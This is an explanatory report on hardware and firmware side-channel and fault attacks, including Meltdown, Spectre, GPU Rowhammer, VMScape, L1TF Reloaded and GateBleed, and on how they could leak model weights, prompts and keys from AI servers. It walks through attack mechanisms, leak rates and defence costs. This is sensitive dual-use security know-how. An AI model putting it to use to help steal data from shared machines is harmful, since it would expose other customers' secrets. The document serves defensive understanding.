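# Hardware and firmware vulnerabilities that leak secrets from AI accelerators and their host systems

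## How chips leak secrets, and where AI systems keep theirs

Hardware vulnerabilities are flaws in the design of a chip. Firmware vulnerabilities are flaws in the software that a manufacturer stores inside a device and that runs below the operating system. Programs rely on the machine to keep their data away from other programs, so either kind of flaw can expose a program's secrets even if the program itself has no errors.

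AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips for the large matrix multiplications inside neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit in servers beside ordinary processors. These servers hold several things worth stealing. One is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) repeats an estimate that the weights of large models such as GPT-4 can represent an investment of more than $100 million. Users' prompts may contain medical or business secrets. Cryptographic keys, often only a few dozen bytes long, can give an attacker access to the rest.

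Some attacks read such data directly. Others infer a secret through a side channel, a by-product of computing such as time, power use or radio emission. Many side channels start in the microarchitecture, the internal design of a chip, which includes its caches, predictors and buffers. Programs can detect the microarchitecture's effects even though designers meant to hide them, and the cache is the simplest example.

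### Caches and timing

A processor can wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) note in *Spectre Attacks*. To reduce this delay, chip designers add caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Caches store data in fixed-size chunks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. Modern Intel processors usually have three levels of cache, two private to each core and a third shared by all cores. A read that finds its data in a cache (a hit) is faster than one that does not (a miss), and a miss leaves a copy of the data in the cache for later reads.

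Anyone who can time a read can tell whether the data was already in the cache. Flush+Reload works on memory that the attacker and victim share, such as the single copy of a common software library that an operating system keeps for all programs. The attacker removes a chosen line from the cache, lets the victim run for a while, then times a read of that line. A fast read means the victim accessed the line in the meantime. If the two share no memory, the attacker can use Prime+Probe, which involves filling part of the cache with the attacker's own data and checking later which pieces the victim's activity has pushed out.

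The attacker learns that someone used the line, but not what it contains. That is enough to leak information about a secret whenever the choice of what to use depends on that secret. Mohammadi and colleagues describe two experiments, DeepCache and Cache Telepathy, in which attackers worked out the structure of image-recognition networks by watching which parts of a shared mathematics library the networks used.

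Two cooperating programs can also use timing deliberately to pass data, which is called a covert channel. The sender accesses a cache line to send a one and leaves it alone to send a zero, and the receiver times its own access to that line to read the bit. Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks disclosed in January 2018, both contain a covert channel in which the sender is a set of instructions that the processor runs and then cancels.

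### Meltdown: a forbidden read leaves a trace

Each program uses its own set of virtual addresses, which a page table maps to physical memory in units called pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each. The page table also records permissions, including a bit that marks pages only the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, may read.

Until 2018, the major operating systems included the kernel's memory in every program's page table and relied on a permission bit to protect it. They did this because calls to the kernel run faster if the processor doesn't have to switch page tables, as MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions for Lipp et al.'s "Meltdown"* explains. The kernel's portion contained a map of all the machine's physical memory on Linux and OS X, and of a large part of it on Windows. Every program therefore had an address for nearly everything in the machine's memory, including other people's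 data, and a permission check prevented the program from reading it.

Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Meltdown* that Intel processors made the permission check slightly too late. A modern processor starts later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting for data. If an earlier instruction turns out to be illegal, the processor throws away the results of the instructions that followed, but it does not undo the changes those instructions made to the cache.

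Reading a single byte illustrates the whole attack. Suppose a kernel page holds the letter T, which computers store as the number 84. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker sets aside 256 pages of its own memory, numbers them 0 to 255, and makes sure no part of them is in the cache.

1. The attacker's program reads the forbidden byte. The processor fetches it and notices the missing permission, but does not stop the program at once.
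2. In that gap the next instruction is already under way. It takes the fetched value as a page number and reads from the attacker's page 84, and a line of page 84 enters the cache.
3. The processor now stops the illegal read and discards the 84, along with everything that followed from it.
4. The attacker times one read from each of its 256 pages. Page 84 answers quickly and the other 255 slowly, so the byte was 84.

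In their paper, Lipp and colleagues tested the technique on a known value, 84, before using it to steal data. The test used an array access that came after an error and so should never have run. They timed all 256 pages and found one cache hit, on page 84.

Repeating the steps address by address reads out the whole memory. The leak rate, the amount of secret data that an attack recovers per second, reached 503 kilobytes per second in the best case. This speed came partly from sending one bit at a time, because timing 256 pages for every byte took up nearly all of the attack's running time. Sometimes the permission check takes effect before the attack can read the value. The value then tends to come out as zero, so the program tries again.

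A Meltdown attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program. In a cloud where customers' containers (packaged programs with their own files) share one kernel, the attacker could also read other customers' memory. The researchers verified Meltdown only on Intel processors, and according to MIT, recent Intel processors are not vulnerable. Older ones depend on a software patch that removes most of the kernel from programs' page tables.

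### Spectre: the victim's own code leaves the trace

Meltdown works only on processors that make data available before they finish checking permission. Spectre doesn't depend on this flaw, because the attacker causes the victim program to read parts of its own memory that it has permission to read but normally wouldn't read at that point.

Programs often branch, doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Checking the condition may mean waiting for memory, so the processor predicts the outcome from how the branch went before and continues along the predicted path. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. Kocher and colleagues found that on one laptop processor the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the branch and the read that leaks data, which gives some idea of how far ahead a processor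 can run.

A routine in the kernel or in a cryptographic library may accept a number from outside and look up that entry in a table, after checking that the number is within the table's length. The attacker first calls the routine several times with valid numbers, which trains the predictor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then sends a number far out of range, which would make the lookup land on a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory, say 84 again. The table's length is not in the cache, so the check has to wait for it. Meanwhile the processor continues as if the check had succeeded, reads the secret byte, and uses it to pick a place in a second table. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor undoes these steps, but place 84 of the second table stays in the cache, where the attacker finds it by timing, as in Meltdown.

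This attack works even though the victim's check is present and correct. According to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the safety checks of good programming practice give the attack more opportunities.

A second form of Spectre exploits jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The attacker trains the predictor so that the victim briefly jumps to a fragment of its own code that reads memory and leaves a trace in the cache. Horn (2018), who found these flaws independently at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, called the two forms of Spectre "bounds check bypass" and "branch target injection", and Meltdown "rogue data cache load".

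Spectre affects more processors than Meltdown but is harder to exploit. Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips, and they wrote a JavaScript version that read data from the browser running it. Their unoptimised program leaked about 10 kilobytes per second. Project Zero's attack from inside a virtual machine read the host's kernel memory at around 1,500 bytes per second, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which quotes Project Zero's report. Spectre attacks, unlike Meltdown, must be tailored to the victim's software because the attacker has to find a usable piece of code there. Spectre is also harder to fix, and newer variants were still appearing in 2025.

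### Inside an AI server

Both attacks read the CPU's memory, so whether they threaten an AI system depends on what data the server's design places there.

According to NVIDIA, its DGX B300, a large current-generation AI server, has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each (2.3 terabytes in total) and two Intel processors with 2 terabytes of separate memory. It also has network cards, drives, and a small computer for remote management. The Intel processors are the host. They run a Linux operating system and the driver, the privileged software that controls the GPUs.

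*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU driver allocates GPU memory, builds the GPU's page tables, submits commands, and moves data in and out. GPU programs (which NVIDIA calls "kernels", though they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel) run with the lowest privilege and can access only the addresses that the driver has set up for them. Each process has its own GPU page tables, which are stored in the same physical GPU memory as customers' data. An entry can point to memory on the GPU or the host. Changing a few bits in the right entry would therefore redirect a program to memory that belongs to somebody else.

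For that memory, workstation and consumer cards use GDDR, while most data-centre accelerators use HBM, which manufacturers stack close to the processor for higher speed. The GPU also contains a small management processor with its own firmware, which starts the chip and allocates its resources. A flaw in the driver exposes the host's kernel to an attacker, while a flaw in the GPU's firmware exposes the accelerator at a level beneath its other software.

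Fast links connect the parts. NVLink connects the GPUs to one another, so that a model too large for one can spread across eight. PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, connects GPUs, network cards and the host. A device can use PCIe to read and write host memory without involving the host processor. This saves time but is dangerous, so servers have an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device may access. The IOMMU doesn't check what a device writes to the memory it may access, and Lin and colleagues exploited that gap. With the IOMMU switched on, they used a compromised GPU to corrupt data that the driver trusts and that the GPU is allowed to write, and gained full control of the host.

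The management computer, or baseboard management controller, has its own firmware and network port. It gives administrators a remote keyboard, screen and storage, and it runs even when the rest of the server is in standby. An attacker who takes it over works at a level below the operating system and its protections.

Larger machines use the same layout with more processors. NVIDIA's DGX GB300, for example, connects 72 GPUs and 36 host processors in one rack, with 20 terabytes of GPU memory.

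### What lies where while a model answers

The weights start out on a drive or a storage server. When an operator starts a model, the weights usually pass through host memory to the GPUs, and they stay in GPU memory while the model serves requests. The B300's data drives encrypt their contents, which helps if someone steals a drive but doesn't stop a program on the running machine from reading the weights, since an unlocked drive returns plain data. If the operator has encrypted the weight files separately, a processor must decrypt them before use, and both the key and the plain weights are then in memory, normally the host's.

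A prompt takes the opposite route, arriving encrypted from the network. The machine that decrypts it holds the connection's keys and then the readable text. The host splits the text into the units that the model works on and sends them to the GPU. There the model builds up its KV cache, the intermediate data it keeps about the text so that it doesn't have to start over for every new word. The KV cache is ordinary data in GPU memory, not a hardware cache. It is about as sensitive as the user's text because it is derived from it. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a researcher at Binghamton University who writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today, names its leakage as a concern where several customers share a machine.

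Data can move between GPU memory and host memory. With unified virtual memory, when GPU memory is full, the driver automatically moves the least recently used pages to host memory. Serving software may also move KV caches there deliberately. Keys can move from host memory to the GPU. Lin and colleagues point out that cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, keeps secret keys in GPU memory while it runs.

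The time needed to leak a secret depends on its size. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it out of host memory would take a little over three days at Meltdown's best rate, more than five months at the 10 kilobytes per second of the first Spectre program, and about three years at the 1,500 bytes per second of the virtual-machine attack. The weights may be in host memory for only a few minutes, while the model loads. Even at the slowest of these rates, a 32-byte key, once found, leaks in about a fiftieth of a second, and a 6,000-character prompt in four seconds. Slow side channels therefore mainly threaten small secrets, but one of those may be a key that gives access to the weights.

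### Several customers on one GPU

Many operators rent out whole GPUs or whole servers, so other customers can use a chip only before or after the current customer does. But a GPU that idles between requests wastes money, so NVIDIA offers several ways of sharing one.

Time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the whole GPU, is the simplest way to share one. It needs no special hardware. According to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, it is available on every NVIDIA machine type in Amazon's cloud but doesn't isolate memory or computation between the containers that share a GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* also warns of "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas". Page tables probably still stop programs from reading each other's data, because NVIDIA's *Concepts* states that every GPU context (the counterpart of a process) has a distinct address space.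 The warnings probably mean that nothing reserves a fixed share of memory for each program or confines a crash to the program that caused it. All the programs' data can stay in the GPU's memory regardless of which one is running.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets up to 48 programs run at the same time. They have protected address spaces but share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware, and an error in one can bring down the others. NVIDIA designed MPS for cooperating programs and acknowledges that people also use it for unrelated ones. Running programs simultaneously on shared caches is close to ideal for an attacker who measures contention, the slowdown one program causes another by using the same component.

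Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions, called instances. NVIDIA offers it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. On an older A100 card with 40 gigabytes, the administrator builds instances from eight slices of memory and seven of computing units. NVIDIA states that each instance has its own path through the memory system, with separate ports on the chip's internal network, second-level cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to memory. If that holds fully, cache-timing attacks between instances should fail. However, an administrator can subdivide an instance further, and those subdivisions share memory and engines. NVIDIA's list also describes a design made largely with predictable performance in mind, and tenants may still share anything the list omits, such as the power supply or the link to the host.

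### Who attacks, and by which route

What an attacker can do depends first of all on where it stands.

| Position | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|
| Remote user | Can send requests to the model and time the replies; runs no code of its own on the machine |
| Co-tenant | Another customer, whose programs run on the same physical machine or chip |
| Machine operator | Controls the operating system, the driver and usually the firmware |
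| Person with physical access | Can attach probes, hold an antenna near a chip, or remove parts |

The original Meltdown and Spectre attacks are useful to a co-tenant or anyone else who can run code on the machine, including through a web page. An operator ordinarily doesn't need them, because whoever controls the kernel can read the memory directly. Operators matter as attackers only when the customer uses confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-isolated, encrypted environment meant to keep out even the operator.

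An attacker in one of these positions can reach a secret by four routes. The simplest is through leftover data, when the machine gives memory or registers to a new user without erasing what the previous user left there. The attacker doesn't need to measure timing, but does need the luck or skill to be the next user.

Meltdown and Spectre leak secrets through timing, and hardware other than caches can leak them this way too. Recent Intel server processors contain a small matrix accelerator, AMX, which powers down in stages when idle. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues measured wake-up times from about 50 to about 20,000 clock cycles, depending on how long AMX had been idle. An attacker running a program on the same core can therefore work out how long a model has just been computing. This can reveal information that isn't stored as bytes anywhere, such as whether a given sentence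 was in the model's training data. The researchers could determine this with 81 per cent accuracy on a model they had built for the test, a figure they call an upper bound.

Attackers can also take a more active approach and induce errors. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory row by accessing neighbouring rows very frequently. Lin and colleagues used it to alter GPU page tables until their own program could read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' keys and language-model weights.

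The last route is physical emission. A chip's power draw and radio emissions vary with the numbers it processes, so an attacker can measure them to learn about those numbers. The attacker usually has to be nearby. According to Rakin, this route dominates on edge devices such as cameras and drones, which an attacker can buy or pick up, while microarchitectural attacks dominate in shared clouds.

Rakin also argues that no existing side channel can recover the weights of a large language model at scale, and that thieves would do better to build a model that behaves similarly, using coarse information about the weights and their own training. That seems right for attacks that must infer each weight from indirect signals. It doesn't apply to an attacker who changes a page table, because that attacker reads the weights directly.

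### What each kind of evidence can show

A laboratory attack proves only that the attack works on the chip and settings tested. The GPUBreach result depends heavily on those settings. Lin and colleagues tested one workstation card, the RTX A6000, with its error-correcting code (ECC, extra memory bits used to repair or detect flipped bits) switched off. They justify this choice by reporting that two cloud providers rent out such cards with ECC off by default. The setting is therefore realistic for some customers, though it is unclear how many, and the result provides little evidence about servers that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

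The number of published attacks also doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because researchers publish the attempts that work. Mohammadi and colleagues chose some 30 to 40 representative studies for their survey and favoured highly cited ones. That is a sensible way to explain the field, but the sample can't be used to estimate the rate of attacks.

Flaws in shipped products are stronger evidence in one respect, because real customers had the weakness on a known range of devices, often for years. They do not show that anyone exploited it before it was fixed. Where evidence of exploitation is missing, experts estimate what capable attackers would do, and those estimates are only as good as the reasons behind them. Disclosure cases record how manufacturers, governments and researchers behaved after someone found a flaw, but not what thieves did with it.

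Whether attackers have actually used these flaws is the hardest thing to establish. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), a notice about a newer relative of Spectre, says the company was not aware of any real-world exploits of this whole class of flaw, more than seven years after the first disclosure. Intel has an interest in saying so, but the MIT answers also report no known exploits, and add that an attacker would be unlikely to announce one. In 2018, the discoverers' own answer in *Meltdown and Spectre* was "We don't know", because exploitation leaves no traces in traditional log files. Years without a known case suggest that thieves have mostly found easier methods, such as stolen passwords, but don't rule out a careful attacker who used one of these flaws a few times against a valuable target.

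## Experiments on the host processor: speculative execution and its patches

The host processor in a GPU server does little of the model's arithmetic, but weights, prompts and keys usually pass through its memory, where the kernel prevents programs from reading each other's data. On rented machines, software called a hypervisor also divides one physical machine (the host) into several virtual machines (the guests). A customer who rents one of a server's eight GPUs may share the host with the customers who rent the other seven, and the hypervisor has to prevent them from accessing each other's data.

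Kernels and hypervisors depend on the processor to enforce these divisions, but Meltdown and Spectre showed in 2018 that it didn't always do so. Manufacturers and operating-system developers have issued patches ever since. Even so, three attacks published in 2025 (Branch Privilege Injection, VMScape and L1TF Reloaded) each got past a particular defence and read protected memory on machines with the usual patches in place.

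### What the defences block

The patch for Meltdown removes most of the kernel's memory from programs' page tables, so the processor cannot translate the address when a program tries to read that memory. The system must then switch page tables at every call to the kernel, and the slowdown is greatest for programs that call it often, such as busy network servers. The patch does not stop Spectre, because in that attack the kernel's own code reads the memory using the kernel's page table.

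Spectre's first form, which bypasses a check on an externally supplied number, has no general fix. Developers find and fix vulnerable places in their code one at a time, for example by making the processor finish the check before continuing. The second form, in which an attacker trains the processor's branch predictor to send the victim's code to the wrong place, has several broader defences.

One defense is the retpoline, which replaces the kind of jump whose destination the program computes as it runs. It reaches the same destination through a return instruction, arranged so that any misprediction leads to a harmless loop and the processor doesn't use the predictions an attacker planted. Another is a predictor barrier, a command that clears the processor's stored predictions for such jumps. The kernel can issue one when it switches from one customer's program to another's. Newer processors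 also label each prediction with the privilege level that produced it, so that the kernel doesn't follow predictions that an ordinary program created. Labeling takes much less time than clearing the predictor because the processor keeps its useful predictions.

Some attacks work only while attacker and victim run on the same core at the same time. With simultaneous multithreading, most server cores can run two streams of instructions at once, and the streams share the core's caches. Operators can switch this feature off, but that reduces speed considerably. They can instead use core scheduling, which lets two virtual machines share a core only if they are mutually trusted.

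Manufacturers can change some of a processor's behaviour after sale by updating its microcode, a layer of control instructions inside the chip that the machine loads when it starts. An update can repair a faulty barrier or label, but it can't change the chip's physical design.

### Branch Privilege Injection: a prediction with the wrong label

Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), at ETH Zurich, attacked the labels that mark whether a prediction belongs to a program or the kernel. A processor records a new prediction slightly after the jump happens, while other work continues, and it updates its privilege level separately. If a program makes a jump and then immediately calls the kernel, the processor may record the program's prediction after the switch and label it as the kernel's. From then on, the processor will follow that prediction when it runs the kernel.

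The researchers call this kind of fault a branch predictor race condition and found it in all recent Intel processors. It breaks the separation between a program and the kernel, between a guest and the hypervisor, and between execution before and after a predictor barrier. Their full attack ran as an ordinary program on up-to-date Linux and read arbitrary kernel memory on six generations of Intel processors, reaching 5.6 kibibytes per second on one of the newer ones. That is a little over half the speed of the first Spectre program, despite seven years of defences against Spectre.

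Intel released microcode to correct the fault. Xen Project's *Xen Security Notice 3 (CVE-2024-45332) Intel Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), from the developers of a widely used hypervisor, says there are no software mitigations. According to CyberInsider, the ETH researchers proposed two, but both rely on extra processor controls. CyberInsider also reports that the AMD and ARM processors they tested did not show the flaw. Protecting an Intel host therefore depends on its operator installing the update, and a customer who rents a virtual machine usually has no direct way to check whether it has been installed.

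### VMScape: from a guest to the program that serves it

On Linux, a hypervisor often has two parts. KVM is part of the kernel and runs the guest's instructions. A separate program, usually QEMU, runs outside the kernel with ordinary privileges and emulates the guest's disks and other devices. Earlier Spectre patches protected KVM from predictions planted by a guest. A second ETH group, Graf, Rüegge, Hajiabadi and Razavi, found that QEMU had no such protection on many processors.

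Their attack, VMScape, follows the usual Spectre pattern. The guest trains the predictor and then does something that requires QEMU's help. When QEMU runs, the processor follows the planted prediction to a fragment of QEMU's code, which leaves a trace of QEMU's memory in the cache. OODA Loop's *VMScape* gives a leak rate of 32 bytes per second and says the researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* gives 772 seconds, or just under 13 minutes. A 32-byte key takes one second to read at that rate, so in either case the attacker must spend nearly all of the time finding the key.

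The attack works against an unmodified hypervisor in its default configuration. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* lists the affected chips as AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 generations and Intel's older Coffee Lake, and Ubuntu (2025) adds some processors from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer. The AMD chips matter most for AI because AMD's current server processors use Zen cores, and many GPU servers use those processors as hosts. Headlines probably overstated the harm to other customers, however. Each guest normally has its own QEMU process, so the experiment exposed what the provider keeps in the process serving the attacker but did not directly expose a neighbouring guest's memory.

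Linux now issues a predictor barrier after the processor leaves a guest and before QEMU resumes. According to *CVE-2025-40300 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the kernel does this only when control is about to return to a program outside the kernel, which avoids many unnecessary barriers. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* says the barrier is effective in all cases, but other existing controls may be faster on some Intel processors.

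### L1TF Reloaded: two harmless flaws in one attack

The most serious of the three results for a cloud customer uses one of the oldest flaws, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which dates from January 2018 and affects Intel processors up to Coffee Lake. When a page table marks an entry as invalid, the processor should abandon the read. The affected processors stop translating the address, but they still use the physical address in the invalid entry to look in the core's first-level cache. If the data is there, later instructions can briefly use it.

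The faulty lookup is dangerous in a virtual machine because a guest controls its own page tables, so it can write any physical address into an entry and mark the entry invalid. Normally a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls, confines the guest to its own share of the machine's memory, but the faulty lookup skips that second set.

Switching off the second set of tables would stop the leak completely, but it would make virtual machines so slow that providers don't do it. Instead they try to keep secrets out of the cache. They empty the first-level cache before a guest runs, and they use core scheduling so that different customers' guests never share a core at the same time. Together these measures stop one guest from reading another's data, but they leave one gap, because the hypervisor can run on one half of a core while the attacker's guest runs on the other. Linux developers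 knew about this gap and doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice.

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues exploited L1TF using what they call a half-Spectre gadget, which is victim code that contains only the first of Spectre's two reads. It fetches the secret but doesn't leave a readable trace. Developers had left many of these gadgets unpatched because they reveal nothing on their own. But the read copies the secret into the first-level cache, where L1TF can reach it. The attacker calls the hypervisor from one hardware thread, makes it load a chosen piece of memory, and reads the cache from the other thread on the same core.

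The attacker starts out knowing almost nothing about the host, not even where the victim's data is. The researchers' program therefore followed addresses from one kernel data structure to the next until it found the victim's page tables, which let it locate any byte in the victim's virtual machine.

The researchers tested the attack on Google's and Amazon's commercial clouds, using normal customer accounts and no inside information. They had both companies' permission and rented whole hosts to avoid putting other customers' data at risk. The companies confirmed that these hosts run the same hardware and software as shared ones. On Google's N1 machines, the attack took 15 hours on average to steal a web server's private key from another virtual machine while other programs ran to create realistic noise. Security Affairs' *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*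 reports an earlier figure of about 14 hours and says that 25 of 28 runs on six physical hosts succeeded. Neither provider's monitoring detected anything.

An attacker who steals a web server's private key can impersonate the service to its users. If the service is a chatbot and the attacker can also redirect its traffic, the attacker could read prompts as people send them.

Amazon's C5 machines had the same flaws, but the attack on them leaked only harmless information. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the work, says it could learn only which other virtual machines the host was running. Amazon's hypervisor keeps guests' sensitive memory out of its own page tables, so the half-Spectre gadget had no address it could use to load that memory. Google has since deployed a similar measure, and Linux has removed the gadget the attack used. Google also paid the researchers more than $150,000,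 the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

The most useful finding in the paper is the difference between the two clouds. Both had the flaw and the standard patches, but Amazon's customers were safe because of a precaution that would work against many attacks, including ones nobody had yet found.

The newest AI servers have processors without L1TF, but clouds still run many older ones, and *Rain* shows that having the 2018 patches does not justify assuming those are safe.

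### Why variants keep appearing

Hertogh and colleagues blame what they call spot mitigations, patches that make a flaw too difficult to exploit by known methods without removing its cause. L1TF Reloaded fits that explanation well, but the other two attacks suggest a different problem. Intel tried to remove a cause by adding privilege labels to predictions, but the labels were sometimes wrong. VMScape found that designers had separated the guest from the host kernel but had overlooked the need to separate it from the host program. Each new combination of privilege levels needs its own check, and predictor details are mostly secret, so outsiders find the mistakes years later by experiment.

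Better separation of predictions by privilege level would not be enough. The Hacker News' *Researchers Expose New Intel CPU Flaws* (2025) also covers Training Solo, another class of Spectre attack from the same year, in which the attacker gets the victim's own code to train the predictor. The false prediction comes from the same privilege level as the code that uses it, so labeling it with the correct level doesn't stop the attack.

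Speed is the other reason. Prediction is a large part of what makes processors fast, and the measured costs of limiting it vary a great deal with the test:

| Defence | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Intel's microcode for Branch Privilege Injection | Up to 2.7 per cent in lmbench, which times individual operating-system operations |
| Retpolines plus an added processor control, against the same flaw | Up to 8.3 per cent in some benchmarks |
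| No prediction of computed jumps inside the kernel, against the same flaw | As little as 1.7 per cent in UnixBench, a general system test |
| Predictor barrier against VMScape | About 1 per cent in typical use |

The first three figures in the table come from CyberInsider's account of the ETH study and the last from Linux Adictos, a Linux news site. They can't establish which defence slows the processor least, because they mix worst cases with a best case and a typical one. Intel describes the slowdown from its own microcode as "within normal run-to-run variation" on standard benchmarks. This can be consistent with the 2.7 per cent figure, because a test such as lmbench concentrates on the operations these patches slow down, while most applications spend their time on other operations. A server whose GPUs do most of the computing would probably slow down even less, except while it handles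 network traffic or moves data.

Slowdowns of this size are tolerable individually, but complete defences would slow machines more. Without new chips, a provider could close the gap that L1TF Reloaded used only by stopping one of a core's two hardware threads whenever the hypervisor runs on the other. Providers have chosen partial measures that slow machines less, which was understandable because no one had shown a realistic attack on a commercial cloud before 2025.

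### GateBleed: timing a matrix unit as it wakes up

Some operators run models, especially small ones, on the host processor. GateBleed threatens models that use AMX, Intel's matrix unit. Its main form exploits power gating, which cuts power to idle parts of a chip, and doesn't use speculative execution.

One AMX multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is awake, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles in progressively deeper sleep states. To rule out other causes, Kalyanapu and colleagues fixed the clock speed, switched off the processor's other power-saving modes, changed the numbers in the multiplication and tried a second operating system, but the five distinct timing levels remained. The processor's power draw also fell in stages, from 142.08 watts to 138.49. Intel confirmed the findings.

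The attacker's program alternates with the model on the same core. On each turn, the program times a single AMX multiplication, without seeing the model's output or memory. A fast multiplication means the model used AMX a moment ago, and a run of slow ones means the model has stopped computing.

AMX timing is informative only if the model does more work for some inputs than for others. Early-exit models do, because they stop partway through once they are confident of the answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so they are more likely to stop early on them. The researchers built a 24-layer language model that could stop after the twelfth layer, and used AMX timing to guess whether a given sentence had been in its training set. They correctly identified 78 per cent of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others, for an accuracy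 of 81 per cent.

That figure is easy to overrate. If an attacker tested 10,000 sentences, of which 100 were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 1,584 at these error rates. Only about one flagged sentence in 21 would have been in the training data. The attack works better for someone who already has strong grounds for suspicion, such as a publisher who suspects that a particular text was used.

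The model was also tiny. Its dimensions in the original paper imply something like ten million weights, although a panel in the team's 2026 follow-up article labels it a "billion-param LLM". The training set for the language-model tests had 784 English sentences. A model trained on so few examples probably memorises them much more thoroughly than a commercial language model memorises its own training data. Commercial models also mostly don't have early exits of this kind.

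GateBleed can also reveal which part of a mixture-of-experts model handled an input. Such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only some of them, so an attacker who knows which expert was used learns something about the text. In the experiment, one expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The attack identified the expert every time when their depths differed by at least eight layers. Its accuracy was 90 per cent at a difference of five layers, 69 per cent at three and 46 per cent at two, which is no better than guessing.

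The researchers say they patterned this model on Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model. But Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so by the researchers' own numbers the attack should reveal very little about which one ran. They also searched popular machine-learning libraries and found more than a dozen places where private information determines whether AMX runs. In a follow-up article, they acknowledge that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

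Developers sometimes defend against timing attacks by padding the shorter path through an early-exit model with dummy instructions, so that every answer takes the same time. This defence failed in a test on a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The dummy instructions don't use AMX, so it still powered down during the padding, and the attack identified the early exits with 99.72 per cent accuracy over 20,000 trials.

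### GateBleed as a channel for Spectre

Spectre normally leaks the secret through the cache, but hits and misses differ by only a few hundred cycles, and random delays on a busy network hide that difference. AMX's wake-up time is long enough to detect even over such a network. In the remote version of GateBleed, the attacker sends requests that make the server speculatively use AMX only if a secret bit is one. The attacker then sends another request and times the reply.

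This worked at 0.067 bits per second, or one bit every 15 seconds, over one network link that also carried other people's normal traffic. The paper's abstract describes this as "high performance". The rate is high compared with that of NetSpectre, an earlier remote attack that relied on the wake-up time of a different Intel unit and leaked about a millionth of a bit per second on the same network. But it is more than a million times slower than the original Spectre program. Leaking a 32-byte key would take a little over an hour, if the attacker already knew where it was, and a 6,000-character prompt would take more than eight days.

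The attack also requires the server's software to already contain code, reachable over the network, in which a mispredicted check leads to an AMX operation. The researchers argue that this is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it in a deployed product. So far, the remote version shows that the channel exists but is a poor way to steal data.

A GateBleed attack would be hard to detect, however. Three research detectors look for attacks in the processor's counts of events such as cache misses. In the team's comparison, they caught GateBleed at most 10 per cent of the time and the other attacks between 63 and 100 per cent of the time. GateBleed barely changes these event counts because it needs only a wait and a single ordinary multiplication.

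### The price of keeping AMX quiet

All the remedies remove or hide the difference between a sleeping unit and a waking one, and they cost either electricity or time. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured several:

| AMX setting | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully awake | Up to 12 per cent | None |
| Held in the first sleep stage | 8.1 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Held in the second sleep stage | 5 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
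| Always in the deepest sleep stage between uses | None | 35 per cent |
| Reset whenever the core changes programs, fewer than 10 times a second | Under 2 per cent | Under 2 per cent |
| The same reset, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6 per cent | 30 per cent |

The team recommends the reset, which ensures that AMX is in a low-power state at the start of each program's turn. An attacker on the same core therefore can't use that state to learn about the previous program. The reset doesn't stop the remote attack, because the server's own software does both the secret-dependent work and the measurable work without needing a switch to another program.

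Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that removes the deepest sleep stages. According to the follow-up article, the update only partly blocks the remote attack, and the local attack on training data still works. An operator can get most of the protection without the update by keeping untrusted users off cores that run a model.

### Finding the zeros in a model's weights

The same laboratory found a second leak in AMX. In *THOR* (2025), Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues showed that AMX multiplies faster when more of the values are zero. A thousand multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros, 46,000 when half the values were zero and 38,700 when all of them were. The researchers suspect that the unit skips some of the work for zeros, although Intel doesn't document this.

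An attacker can use this effect to find which of a model's weights are zero. A zero input speeds up the computation only if the matching weight isn't zero, because a zero weight makes the product zero whatever the input. The attacker sends many random inputs, times the replies and builds up a score for each weight. Unlike the local form of GateBleed, this attack doesn't require sharing a core with the model, but it does require precise timing on the same server.

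The experiment used a single-layer network with 64 weights, and the attacker learned only whether each weight was zero. The attacker had classified 60 per cent of the weights correctly after 5 minutes and all of them after 50 minutes, a rate of about 77 weights an hour. In a network with many layers, the attacker no longer chooses the inputs to the later layers. Dizani and colleagues present their result as a first step and don't claim to have solved that problem. Most large language models also have few weights that are exactly zero, unless the developer has set some to zero to save computation.

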